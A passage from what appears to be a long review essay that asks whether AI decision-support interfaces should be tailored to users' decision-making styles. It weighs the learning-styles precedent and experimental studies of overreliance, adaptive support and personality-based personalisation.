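The calculation also applies only to accuracy figures for correctly sorted groups. If an experiment sorts people with the same questionnaire, its results already include the sorting error. In this example, users labelled cautious would score about 76.6% with design A and 74.3% with design B, because some of them would really be intuitive. Design A's 4-point advantage for cautious users would appear as 2.3 points, and subtracting the error again would count it twice.

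This dilution can hide a real crossover, so researchers may have missed some by using the poor tests that Taylor and Benbasat criticised. But a designer who had to use the same tests would gain little from those crossovers, because sorting users by a test can't improve accuracy if both groups it creates do best with the same design.

### The precedent of learning styles

Education has a similar theory and a much longer record of testing it. A learning style is the way a student supposedly takes in information best. In the popular version of the theory, "visual" learners should get pictures and "verbal" learners should get words. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Learning Styles* at the request of a psychology journal. They call the idea that teaching should fit the student's preference the meshing hypothesis. An earlier review had counted 71 learning-style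 schemes, and companies were selling tests and training courses based on them.

Pashler and colleagues trace these schemes to Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and to the Myers–Briggs personality test, which drew on it. Mason and Mitroff's "thinking-sensation" managers come from the same tradition. Pashler and colleagues found little support for the Myers–Briggs assumption that people fall into distinct groups, but suggested that learning one's type has a lasting appeal.

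The reviewers set four requirements for evidence that would justify teaching by style:

1. Researchers divide students into groups by learning style.
2. They randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods.
3. All students take the same final test.
4. The method that gives the best results for one group differs from the method that gives the best results for another.

These requirements allow one group to outscore the other with every method, as long as the groups' best methods differ. They also don't require the best method to match the student's preference. If visual learners did best with words and verbal learners with pictures, that would justify using different methods, although it would refute the meshing hypothesis. The same test works for AI support if screens replace teaching methods and a common set of decisions replaces the final exam.

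Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that students have preferences, and that their answers to preference questionnaires are fairly consistent from one day to another. In the huge literature on learning styles and classroom teaching, they found just one study that might meet their requirements. It tested 324 gifted high-school students, but the relevant analysis used only 112 of them, and the researchers removed outlying scores without saying why. In a footnote, Pashler and colleagues add a study of computer training that also appeared to contain one crossover.

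Several well-designed studies have found no benefit from matching. The closest to AI support is a set of three experiments by Massa and Mayer (2006), who built a computer lesson on electronics with optional help screens, some explaining terms in text and others using diagrams. Students' questionnaire answers were related to the kind of help they chose, but students did no better when the help matched their preference. This was true for each of the nearly 20 measures the researchers used to separate visual from verbal learners.

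The questionnaires could therefore predict what people would choose without showing what would help them. The same could be true of AI support. Buckpassers readily open the AI's verdict, but that doesn't show which screen would help them.

Cook and colleagues (2009) got another negative result when they taught 123 doctors training in internal medicine, presenting either a clinical problem or the relevant information first. They expected "sensing" learners to do better with the problem first and "intuitive" learners with the information first, but found no support for this.

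Users' impressions may not show which design is best either. People in the 403-person experiment correctly judged which reports would cause trouble. But Pashler and colleagues describe many studies in which learners expected to do better under conditions that researchers knew were worse. For example, spacing out practice can feel slow but often improves long-term memory.

### Where crossovers have appeared

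The review did find some crossovers when researchers grouped students by ability. In one study, fourth-grade pupils learned fractions either from a teacher who led the whole class through examples or by working at their own pace. The researchers measured ability with a group version of the Embedded Figures Test, which had given designers no reason to vary reports. On the harder problems, though, high scorers did better at their own pace and low scorers did better with the teacher leading.

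Other studies found no such pattern, and one found nearly the reverse. Pashler and colleagues concluded that these interactions occur but that it is hard to determine when. They saw more promise in specific mental skills than in general aptitude. Callender and McDaniel (2007), for example, studied readers who have difficulty forming a coherent picture of a text. Questions within a textbook chapter helped these readers learn the material the questions covered. More skilled readers gained nothing from the questions and learned less of the other material. The researchers chose a method to address a particular difficulty, which is more specific than designing for a "cautious" user.

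Even a real crossover might not be worth using. Pashler and colleagues point out that schools would have to assess students, train teachers and develop materials for each style, so the benefit would have to be large, robust and greater than that of spending the money in other ways. A language model makes extra versions much cheaper to write, but someone still has to test each one, and users still have to spend time on a questionnaire.

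Even without a crossover in accuracy, tailoring can be justified if it spares some users a burden that doesn't help them. In a footnote, Pashler and colleagues accept that sorting might be worthwhile if a method helped one group and had no effect on the other. Suppose a compulsory wait before accepting AI advice made quick users more accurate but not vigilant ones. Imposing the wait on everyone would be the simplest way to achieve the highest accuracy, but it would waste the vigilant users' time. If that time mattered enough, a designer would have a reason to impose the wait only on quick users.

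### What later reviews found

Later research has mostly supported the 2008 conclusion. Australian Catholic University's guide *Learning styles* cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Peterson and Meissel that combined the results of 15 studies and found negligible effects.

Hattie and O'Leary (2025) combined 17 meta-analyses. According to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), they separated studies that tested matching from studies that only correlated learning styles with achievement. Matching had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to just below the 52nd.

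The correlation between style and achievement was 0.24. *From Categories to Clarity*, an article from the Association for Business Psychology, notes that this accounts for less than 6% of the variation in achievement. Hattie and O'Leary argue that many of these correlational studies confuse styles with learning strategies, which are things students do and can learn to do differently.

Some pooled results are more favourable to matching. Across 21 studies of visual, verbal and similar styles, students did better on average with matched instruction, by about 0.3 standard deviations. However, only 26% of the learning measures showed a crossover, and 16 of the studies fell short of a common quality standard. Matching can have an average benefit without a crossover when one method is best for everyone, if the group matched to that method gains a lot and the other group loses only a little from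 being matched to a different one.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles*, a guide for schools last updated in October 2025, gives no estimate of the effect because no study met its criteria. It also warns that students who are labelled may come to believe that effort won't help them or use the label as an excuse for failure. An AI system that told users they were "buckpassers" could carry a similar risk.

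The record on learning styles is a reason to demand strong evidence for tailoring to decision-making style, but it can't show that such tailoring fails, because remembering a lesson is a different task from deciding whether to accept advice. Pashler and colleagues also stressed that many versions of the learning-styles theory were untested and that it would be a mistake to treat them all as refuted.

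### Styles that change with the situation

Even an accurate test may describe how a person usually decides but not how they are deciding now. A nurse might spend weeks comparing schools for her child but choose quickly on a busy ward. Stress can also change how people decide, which the theory behind the Melbourne questionnaire allows for. Similarly, the Education Endowment Foundation reports that learning preferences vary between situations and over time, and may depend partly on the task.

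Defenders of styles reply that a style can be flexible and still be real. David Kolb, who developed one of the best-known learning-style tests, described a style as a preference that "changes slightly from situation to situation" but has some long-term stability (quoted in EduTechWiki's *Learning style*). Kozhevnikov, Evans and Kosslyn (2014) include this flexibility in their account of cognitive style, calling styles "environmentally sensitive individual differences in cognition" in their article's title.

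This is a reasonable defence of the concept, since people can differ on average even if each person varies. It helps less if a designer plans to test users once and give them the same screen from then on. In the earlier example, the correlation between measured and true style was 0.86. Suppose the correlation between a person's usual style and their style during a particular decision is 0.7, another invented figure. If the two sources of error are independent, the test score's correlation with style at that moment is 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.60.

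The median-split formula then puts only about 71% of users on the correct side of the median. The other 29% lose an average of 5 points, which reduces the gain from tailoring to about half a point. Retesting users before every decision would reduce the error, but few borrowers would answer 22 questions each time they compared two loans.

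## Two alternatives: adapting to behaviour, and one interface for every style

A questionnaire records how people say they usually decide, and a designer has to guess from that how they will decide next. A system can avoid some of this guesswork by observing what a user does with its advice. If a borrower accepts two bad recommendations in a row, the system has a reason to change its interface, regardless of the borrower's questionnaire answers. Some researchers don't sort users and instead look for one interface that works for every style.

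### Overreliance as a measurable habit

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each patient was a logic puzzle, solved using a list of the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so medical knowledge didn't help. A patient could have two correct medicines, and the better one treated more symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice before answering, some saw it after giving a first answer, and some never saw it. Others got a random mix of all three.

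For each participant with AI help, the researchers calculated:

overreliance rate = answers that matched the AI's ÷ cases in which the AI's advice was wrong or second-best

This is looser than the strict definition of overreliance, because participants who saw the advice first never recorded their own answer. It also counts people who check that the recommended medicine works, accept it and miss a better one, which is satisficing rather than blind trust in the AI.

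The researchers called the half of participants with higher rates of overreliance "overreliers". In a single 20-minute session with 316 people, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. If the groups were equal in size, the test statistics imply that roughly two-thirds of participants stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. The habit is real but far from fixed, and the evidence comes from one task on one day.

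Overreliance also varied with time pressure. Among people who saw the advice first, the overreliance rate was 59% with a countdown timer and 41% without one. In another experiment, 159 people worked in four short shifts, with the timer on in every other shift. Behaviour in the first shift predicted behaviour in the remaining shifts for people who started with the timer, but not for those who started without it. The analysis of the second group included only 41 people, so it could have missed a moderate link.

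The researchers measured Need for Cognition (NFC) and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). None was significantly related to overreliance, although people with higher NFC tended to overrely slightly less when there was no timer. The NFC scores were noisy because they came from only four questions, and the researchers suggest that the game-like puzzles may have motivated even people who usually dislike effortful thinking.

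Overreliers and non-overreliers seemed to need different help. On hard puzzles with the timer running, overreliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. Non-overreliers scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

### Personalising after two wrong recommendations

In a follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could use this difference. They kept the alien task and added probe questions, in which the AI was set to recommend a wrong medicine. Someone who accepts the wrong answer to an easy puzzle probably hasn't checked it.

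In the first experiment, with 147 participants, two probes were enough to classify people as overreliers or non-overreliers with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, NFC or openness didn't improve the result. This accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the researchers defined the groups by behaviour on all questions in the first ten minutes, including the probes.

The second experiment had 526 participants. Everyone began with a random mix of support. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the system classified each person and switched to one of four policies. The researchers had derived two of these policies from the 2024 study's data, one for each group.

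| Situation | Policy for overreliers | Policy for non-overreliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain, easy puzzle | Advice first | User answers first, then sees advice |
| AI certain, hard puzzle | Advice first | Advice first |
| AI uncertain | No advice | Advice first |

Some participants got the policy meant for their own group, and some got the other group's. The rest always saw the advice first or continued with the random mix. The next table shows how many percentage points each group's average score was above or below the AI's.

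| | Policy for overreliers | Policy for non-overreliers | Advice always first | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliers | +3 | −3 | −3 | −10 |
| Non-overreliers | +8 | +5 | +9 | +9 |

Overreliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any other. The differences among non-overreliers were not significant, and neither was the overall advantage of personalising.

The table also suggests a simpler design, which is to give everyone the policy for overreliers. Based on the group averages, this would have put the average score nearly 6 points above the AI's, compared with about 4 points for the personalised system. Non-overreliers were also faster with that policy, taking 40 seconds per puzzle rather than the 51 they took with their own. There was no reliable crossover interaction, in which each group does best with its own policy, so the experiment is better evidence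 for adapting to the case than for adapting to the person.

The policy for overreliers also had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers built the AI to be uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so withholding uncertain advice removed every wrong answer except the deliberate probes. A real system is sometimes confidently wrong, so knowing which users tend to accept its errors might be more useful there.

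In the follow-up, overreliers scored significantly lower on NFC in the first experiment, but not in the larger second one. In the second, they scored clearly lower on actively open-minded thinking, which the researchers hadn't measured before.

### How Modiste learns which help works

Swaroop and colleagues sorted people into two groups and used rules prepared in advance. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that learns separate rules for each person. It uses a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that learns only about the options it tries, so it must divide its choices between the best option so far and those it has hardly tried. In Modiste, the options are forms of support, and the context is the case to be decided.

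1. A case arrives. At the start, Modiste knows nothing about the person and assumes a 50% chance of error with every form of support.
2. It picks the form with the lowest estimated error for a case like this one, with some allowance for forms it has rarely tried.
3. The person sees that support and answers.
4. Modiste checks the answer and tells the person whether they were right and whether the support was.
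5. It stores the result and updates its estimates before the next case.

The more successful of Modiste's two versions estimates a user's error rate from the most similar past cases. Suppose a user has answered eight similar mathematics questions, making one error on the four answered alone and two on the four answered with a language model's help. The estimated error rate is 25% alone and 50% with help, so Modiste will probably hide the model's answer on the next similar question. It may show the same user the model's answer on a biology question.

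Bhatt and colleagues first ran simulations based on the results of 20 real participants. When a person did equally well with every form of support, there was nothing to gain from learning which one to offer. When one form was best for a person on every kind of case, Modiste was not significantly better than the alternatives. It clearly helped when the best form varied with the kind of case. On an image task, such people's error rate with Modiste was 8 percentage points above the lowest they could achieve, compared with 15 points under a shared policy. The researchers made the shared policy by majority vote from ten people's learned policies.

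They then tested the tool with 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted the images so that the model was more useful for deer and cats, while other people's answers were more useful for horses and frogs. The better version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than the shared policy and every fixed form of support.

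That result is weaker evidence for personalising than it seems. The corruption was the same for everyone, so a good shared policy could also have learned to show the model's prediction for cats and other people's answers for frogs. Modiste may have done better because combining ten people's votes produced a poor shared policy, not because participants needed different things. Each condition also had only five people.

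The other 50 participants answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. Modiste led to better results than working alone, but no better than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better when they saw it. Modiste learned different rules for different people, and it stopped showing the model's mathematics answers to some people who were good at the subject. There would have been even less reason to personalise if the model had been reliable in all four subjects.

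### What learning from behaviour costs

A tool that adapts to users' behaviour has to learn from their early decisions before it can tailor its support. Modiste's participants classified 100 images or answered 60 questions, and the researchers compared error rates over only the last ten, which leaves out mistakes made while the tool was still learning. With five kinds of animal and three forms of support, 100 images provide fewer than seven trials of each combination on average. Probe questions need fewer decisions, but they require deliberately wrong advice. In a real loan application, that would mean recommending the more expensive loan to see whether the borrower objects. Practice cases would avoid the harm, but people may check the advice less carefully when nothing is at stake.

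A system that adapts to behaviour also needs access to the correct answers. Modiste relies on having the correct answer immediately, which is possible in tasks such as identifying a frog in a picture. But a doctor may wait weeks for a test that confirms a diagnosis, and a manager never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Without correct answers, a system can measure only how often people agree with it, and they may agree often because they judge its advice well or because they accept it without thinking.

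Behaviour can also change after the system has measured it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reports that overreliance increased with repeated use of an AI that made recommendations, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period. A user who checks everything in the first week may have stopped checking by the third month. The system can give more weight to recent behaviour, but it then has less data to learn from.

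The support itself can cause the drift. In the second experiment of the 2025 follow-up, non-overreliers who kept getting the random mix accepted wrong advice 18% of the time in the second half of the session, compared with 41% for those switched to the policy designed for them. Swaroop and colleagues think that the random mix taught people to verify the AI's answers and that the switch came before they had learned to. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a system should keep measuring people even after it has classified them correctly.

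### One interface tested against five styles

The GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) method uses styles without sorting users by them. Its developers wanted to find software problems that affect women and men differently, but they based the method on five scales that describe how people approach technology. A design team imagines using a product as each of three fictional people. "Abi" is at one end of all five scales, "Tim" is at the other, and "Pat" has a mixture. The team then changes the product for everyone wherever one of the three would get stuck.

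The table lists the five scales. Its last column applies them to the AI loan adviser and contains untested illustrations.

| Scale | Abi's end | Tim's end | A feature that might serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to technology risk | Avoids risk | Tolerates risk | A way to undo an accepted recommendation |
| Confidence with computers | Lower than peers | Higher than peers | Plain instructions that experienced users can skip |
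| Motivation | Wants to complete the task | Enjoys the technology | The two loans first, with optional tools below |
| Information processing | Gathers everything first | Acts on selected pieces | Total costs in one line, with full details one click away |
| Learning | Follows a process | Tinkers | A step-by-step guide beside sliders that reset |

GenderMag's scales only partly match decision-making styles. Comprehensive information processing resembles vigilance, but there is no scale for buckpassing. GenderMag also covers avoiding technology risk, one meaning of "cautious" that the usual decision-making questionnaires don't measure.

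In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) applied the five scales to 16 experiments on AI features in office software such as PowerPoint. The experiments compared products that followed a published design guideline with products that violated it. The guidelines include making clear how often the AI may be wrong and making its mistakes easy to correct. In almost all the experiments, participants preferred the product that followed the guideline.

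The researchers then separated the 1,016 participants who had completed GenderMag's questionnaire by their position on each scale, and found 112 patterns that the overall averages had hidden. Following a guideline tended to improve the product overall, but some design choices affected risk-averse and risk-tolerant people differently, and the same kinds of difference appeared on the other four scales. The experiments measured how people felt about the products, not whether they made better decisions.

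Product teams can find and fix some of these problems. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) studied three teams working on AI products. Using GenderMag, the teams found 83 places where a product put people with certain approaches at a disadvantage, and their fixes addressed 47 of them. This result is a count of problems addressed, which is easier to achieve than a gain in accuracy.

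Fixing a barrier for one group can also help everyone else. *Oregon State University researchers create method to make software more gender-inclusive*, an article in the student newspaper The Daily Barometer, describes a Microsoft product that its designers revised with GenderMag. Both women and men succeeded more often with the new version. If most improvements to AI advisers worked this way, designers would have little reason to build a second version for another decision-making style.

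### Support that starts from the user's reasoning

A single interface can also help each person differently by responding to what they write. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants for choosing exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments traded like a single share. The first, RecommendAI, listed funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The second, ExtendAI, had users write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into the text. It might point out that two funds overlapped, but its instructions ruled out recommending specific trades. Both assistants used the language model GPT-4o.

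Twenty-one people, nearly all with experience of such funds, each built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor aged 40. They first chose from 31 funds without help, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order. The study simulated the market two years at a time with invented news and prices, so participants couldn't rely on memories of real events.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
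|---|---|---|
| Average time on the revision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Said they gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

ExtendAI also led to a more even spread of investments across countries, while RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the study doesn't establish that either assistant produces better portfolios.

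Many people who used RecommendAI felt sure of their decisions but were later disappointed, which Reicherts and colleagues say may be a form of overreliance. With ExtendAI, people's confidence matched their later satisfaction, possibly because writing out a plan made them more aware of its risks.

ExtendAI had its own weaknesses. Some participants found it tedious to write down their reasons, and some read the comments as confirmation that they had been right. ExtendAI was most useful to people who were still making up their minds. Those who already had a detailed plan gained little, partly because they didn't want to change it. A buckpasser might gain least of all, since someone who wants the AI to choose has few reasons of their own to write down.

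### What defenders of archetypes can answer

The near-even split in preferences is an argument for archetypes. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that there are two distinct groups, people who welcome ready-made recommendations and people who want to stay involved in the decision. A single interface with either assistant might therefore annoy about half its users, and a compromise might satisfy neither group.

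However, the researchers didn't give participants a decision-style questionnaire, so the split can't show that style explains the preferences. Preferences are also a poor measure of how well people decide. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. To justify two versions, designers would need evidence that users with different styles make better decisions with different versions.

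Optional features don't fully answer the objection either. A single interface can keep details behind a button, but the designer still has to decide what appears first. Vigilant users may open the details and buckpassers may not, so the default matters most for buckpassers.

The case for archetypes is stronger at first use. Someone borrowing money for a new roof may consult the adviser only once. Modiste would not have 60 earlier decisions to learn from, and the system would not have time to observe how the borrower responds to wrong advice. A questionnaire provides some information, even if weak, before the first recommendation.

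A system could start with the questionnaire and rely on it less as evidence accumulates. Buçinca and colleagues' reinforcement-learning system already combines a trait with observed behaviour. A simple version would estimate a user's overreliance rate like this:

estimated rate = (*k* × questionnaire estimate + wrong recommendations accepted) ÷ (*k* + wrong recommendations seen)

The number *k* is how many observed cases the questionnaire counts as. Suppose *k* is 2 and people with a certain buckpassing score accept 60% of wrong recommendations on average. The estimate for a new user with that score starts at 60%. If the user rejects the first two wrong recommendations, it falls to (2 × 0.6 + 0) ÷ (2 + 2), or 30%. After ten wrong recommendations, the questionnaire accounts for one-sixth of the estimate.

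The right value of *k* depends on how well decision-making style predicts what people do with AI advice. If style barely predicts this, *k* should be close to zero, and the borrower with the leaking roof should see the same first screen as everyone else.

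## Do decision-making styles predict how people use AI advice?

The food-myth experiment by Mei and colleagues is the largest test of whether decision-making style predicts how people use AI advice. They registered nine predictions in advance. The 810 volunteers were aged 12 to 90 and came from 69 countries. Each judged ten claims, and the AI's optional verdict was right on six and wrong on four.

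The predictions covered three patterns from the Melbourne questionnaire and three behaviours. Four of the nine held.

| Pattern | Opening the verdict | Time spent on explanations | Self-reported reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Predicted more; no link | Predicted more; held | Predicted less; no link |
| Hypervigilance | Predicted more; no link | Predicted less; no link | Predicted more; no link |
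| Buckpassing | Predicted more; held | Predicted less; held | Predicted more; held |

Mei and colleagues suggest that vigilance and hypervigilance had few effects because those scores varied less than buckpassing scores. That may be true of vigilance, since nearly everyone scored high on it. But relative to the length of the scale, hypervigilance scores varied as much as buckpassing scores. A likelier reason is that many hypervigilant people are also buckpassers (the correlation was 0.59). The analysis compared people who differed on one pattern but not the other, so hypervigilance could explain little beyond what buckpassing already did.

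Nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. If these tests are independent, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Judging by the published coefficients and their errors, probably only the link between buckpassing and self-reported reliance would meet that threshold. Among high buckpassers, 20% said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low buckpassers. Both measures are self-reported, though, and people who say they leave decisions to others may also be more willing to say they relied on an AI.

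### How much buckpassing changes behaviour

Low buckpassers opened the AI's verdict on 25% of claims and high buckpassers on 33%.

In the statistical model, each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale raises the odds of opening the verdict (the probability of opening it divided by the probability of not opening it) by about 6% (a log-odds coefficient of 0.062). Six points, or about two standard deviations, raise the odds by 45%. Someone who would otherwise open a quarter of the verdicts would open about a third.

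When the researchers controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI, the coefficient fell to 0.048 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Younger people scored higher on buckpassing and also opened more verdicts, so part of the original link may reflect age. Controlling for knowledge could also hide part of the real effect, because buckpassers may lack confidence and therefore rate their own knowledge lower.

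Knowledge of the topic mattered far more than buckpassing. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had 81% higher odds of opening a verdict than people who rated it above average. Buckpassing scores would have to differ by the scale's full 12 points to match that difference. A designer would therefore learn more from one question about nutrition knowledge than from six about buckpassing.

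Decision-making style explained little of the variation in whether participants opened the AI's verdicts. The three style scores, which are the model's fixed effects, accounted for 0.6% of it (R-squared = 0.006). The whole model accounted for 47% (R-squared = 0.470) because it also allowed each participant and each claim to have its own tendency. Some people open many verdicts whatever the claim, and there are some claims on which nearly everyone consults the AI.

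Part of that large figure comes from differences between the claims, but people also differ a great deal. The share of verdicts a person opened had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If everyone had the same 30% chance of opening each verdict, random variation alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points over ten claims. So people do differ consistently, at least within one session, but the questionnaire captures very little of that difference.

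The results for reading time are similar. Participants who opened an explanation took 14 seconds on average to give their final answer. They took 0.4 seconds less for each additional point of buckpassing and 0.5 seconds more for each additional point of vigilance. A difference of two standard deviations in either style corresponds to about 2.4 seconds. People with below-average nutrition knowledge took about 4 seconds longer than those with above-average knowledge. Style didn't predict who opened an explanation.

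### Why accuracy did not differ

High buckpassers judged 68% of the claims correctly and low buckpassers 71%. With controls, the odds ratio for a correct answer was 1.00 per point of buckpassing (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.03). At the lower end of that interval, six extra points would reduce accuracy from 70% to about 67%. A large loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude a small one.

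High buckpassers opened 8 percentage points more verdicts than low buckpassers, but this difference is too small to produce an accuracy gap that this experiment could detect. Participants were right 23% of the time after opening a wrong verdict and 57% of the time when they left it closed. If opening the verdict caused this whole gap, high buckpassers would lose 0.08 × 34, or 2.7 points of accuracy on claims where the AI was wrong. Where the AI was right, opening the verdict went with a gain of 6 points, so they would gain about 0.5. With four wrong verdicts and six right ones, the net loss would be about 0.8 points.

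The verdict probably didn't cause the whole gap, since people tend to ask for help on the claims they find hardest. Difficulty alone can't explain it, though, because someone guessing between "fact" and "myth" would be right half the time, well above 23%. Either the AI misled many of these participants, or they were already mistaken and opened the verdict to confirm their belief. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations because they neither recorded an answer before the verdict appeared nor chose at random who saw it.

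For the same reason, Mei and colleagues can't say whether buckpassers overrely on a verdict once they have seen it. On claims with a wrong verdict, whether or not participants opened it, high buckpassers were right 45% of the time and low buckpassers 49%, a difference that was not significant.

### Rational users and an assistant that summarises

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* found links between decision-making style and the use of an assistant that made no recommendations. Participants chose between two options, such as two apartments, by revealing facts about them one at a time. The assistant, SERA, summarised notes that participants had typed in and asked what they still needed to know.

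The correlations of about 0.2 between use of SERA and the rational and avoidant styles, which form part of the case for tailoring, are less reliable than they look. They come from the first of two experiments, which had 54 participants, only 37 of whom had access to SERA. With 54 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.14, but the reported values are 0.028 and 0.025. Those values fit about 117 observations, which suggests that the analysis counted several decisions by the same person as if different people had made them. The researchers also tested five styles and five personality traits against three kinds of behaviour. Two of these 30 correlations were significant, and chance alone would usually produce one or two.

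The second experiment had 54 new participants, 36 of them with SERA. People who scored higher on the rational style again asked for more summaries. The correlation was 0.36, with a wide margin of error (about 0.04 to 0.62) because the sample was small. This link has now appeared in both experiments, so it may be real. The avoidant style was no longer significantly correlated with requests, which leaves little evidence that avoidant people turn to the assistant because a choice feels too uncertain.

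Even the rational result is hard to reconcile with the food-myth experiment, where vigilant people, who also search thoroughly, opened no more verdicts than others. The results may differ because the kind of help differed. A summary of their own notes helps thorough people with the comparison they were already making, while a verdict would replace it.

### How AI sways reflective and intuitive people

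In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) tried to measure how far AI advice moves each person's judgment. They asked 202 online workers to decide whether patients had diabetes, based on six facts such as age and blood glucose. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence immediately, saw the recommendation after giving a first answer, or were shown only which two facts had most influenced the AI. Each person judged 30 patients and then took the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers classified people with no correct answers as intuitive, those with three as reflective, and the rest as moderately reflective.

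Their model assumes that a person gives each fact *x* a weight *w* and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the person answers "diabetes". An immediate recommendation changes the weights:

new weights = *w* + (direction × AI confidence × δ)

The direction is +1 if the AI recommends "diabetes" and −1 if it doesn't. The number δ (delta) is how far this person moves towards the AI, and it is negative for someone who tends to do the opposite of what the AI recommends. Suppose a patient's total is −0.2, so the person would answer "no diabetes". The AI recommends "diabetes" with 90% confidence, the person's δ is 0.3 for every fact, and the patient's facts add up to 1.5. The total rises by 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.5, or about 0.4, to about 0.2, so the person's answer changes to "diabetes".

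Immediate recommendations influenced reflective people more than intuitive or moderately reflective people. When people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, it again influenced reflective people more, but only if it agreed with their answer. When the AI disagreed, the groups didn't differ significantly. Explanations without a recommendation had the most effect on intuitive people, who gave more weight to the highlighted facts than moderately reflective people did. Intuitive and fully reflective people didn't differ significantly.

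The AI was right 87% of the time, so following it was usually wise, and Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people may have noticed its accuracy. The evidence therefore isn't enough to conclude that designers should protect reflective people from recommendations or intuitive people from explanations.

The measure of influence may also partly reflect skill. People who saw the recommendation at once never recorded what they would have decided alone, so the model assumed they would have decided like an average person. A reflective participant who was good at reading blood-sugar results would agree with an accurate AI more often than an average person would, and the model would count this extra agreement as influence. People who answered before seeing the recommendation provide a better test because their own opinion is on record. Among them, the groups differed only when the AI agreed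 with the first answer, which is when reliance is hardest to see.

The groups were also small. About 50 people received each form of help, so splitting them by test score leaves an average of 17 per group.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check an AI's labels for toxic internet comments. The interface highlighted the words that had influenced each label. The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and the Big Five personality traits were linked to how much people engaged with the task, how much they trusted the system and how well they understood it.

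Age and the five personality traits predicted very little. Older people and people high in openness scored lower on a test of how the system worked, and age and the traits together explained about 11% of the variation in those scores. No model predicting engagement or trust was significant overall. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different.

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, suspected that poor measurement had hidden real differences. They recruited a separate sample, also of 149 people, and replaced the ten-item personality questionnaire with a 44-item one. They also tested participants' knowledge of machine learning instead of using self-ratings. Participants predicted whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanation. The AI was wrong about four of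 the eight. The researchers could therefore see who changed a right answer to a wrong one and who kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

Better measurement made little difference. Demographics, experience and personality, each tested separately, did not predict reliance in the usual linear models, which assume that each extra point on a trait has the same effect. Some links appeared in models that allow curves and combinations of traits. For example, people with middling conscientiousness gained the most confidence from the AI's help, and people who knew more about machine learning less often relied on the AI inappropriately.

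These results are suggestions for later studies to test. Flexible models can find curves in noise, especially when a study tests many traits and several outcomes with 149 people. The flexible models also found a straight-line link between knowledge and inappropriate reliance that the linear models had missed, so this result depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. Khadar and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 50% on the knowledge test, which narrowed the differences they could observe.

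Neither team measured decision-making style, so their results are evidence against personalising by personality but only indirect evidence about buckpassing or vigilance. The same is true of the alien-medicine experiments, in which Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between personality and overreliance.

Cau and Spano studied Need for Cognition (NFC), which is closer to a decision-making style. Their 288 participants approved or rejected eight loan applications, either alone or with one of five kinds of AI help. People high in NFC were no more accurate than people low in it and found the task no easier. The difference in accuracy was 0.03 in log-odds (standard error 0.10), so a modest difference in either direction is still possible. For example, if the low group were right 60% of the time, the high group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 65%.

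Cau and Spano found that people low and high in NFC both ranked the AI's explanation above its prediction. They had expected people low in NFC to pay more attention to the prediction, because explanations take effort to read. The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect than any trait in these studies. High confidence more than tripled the odds that participants agreed with the AI.

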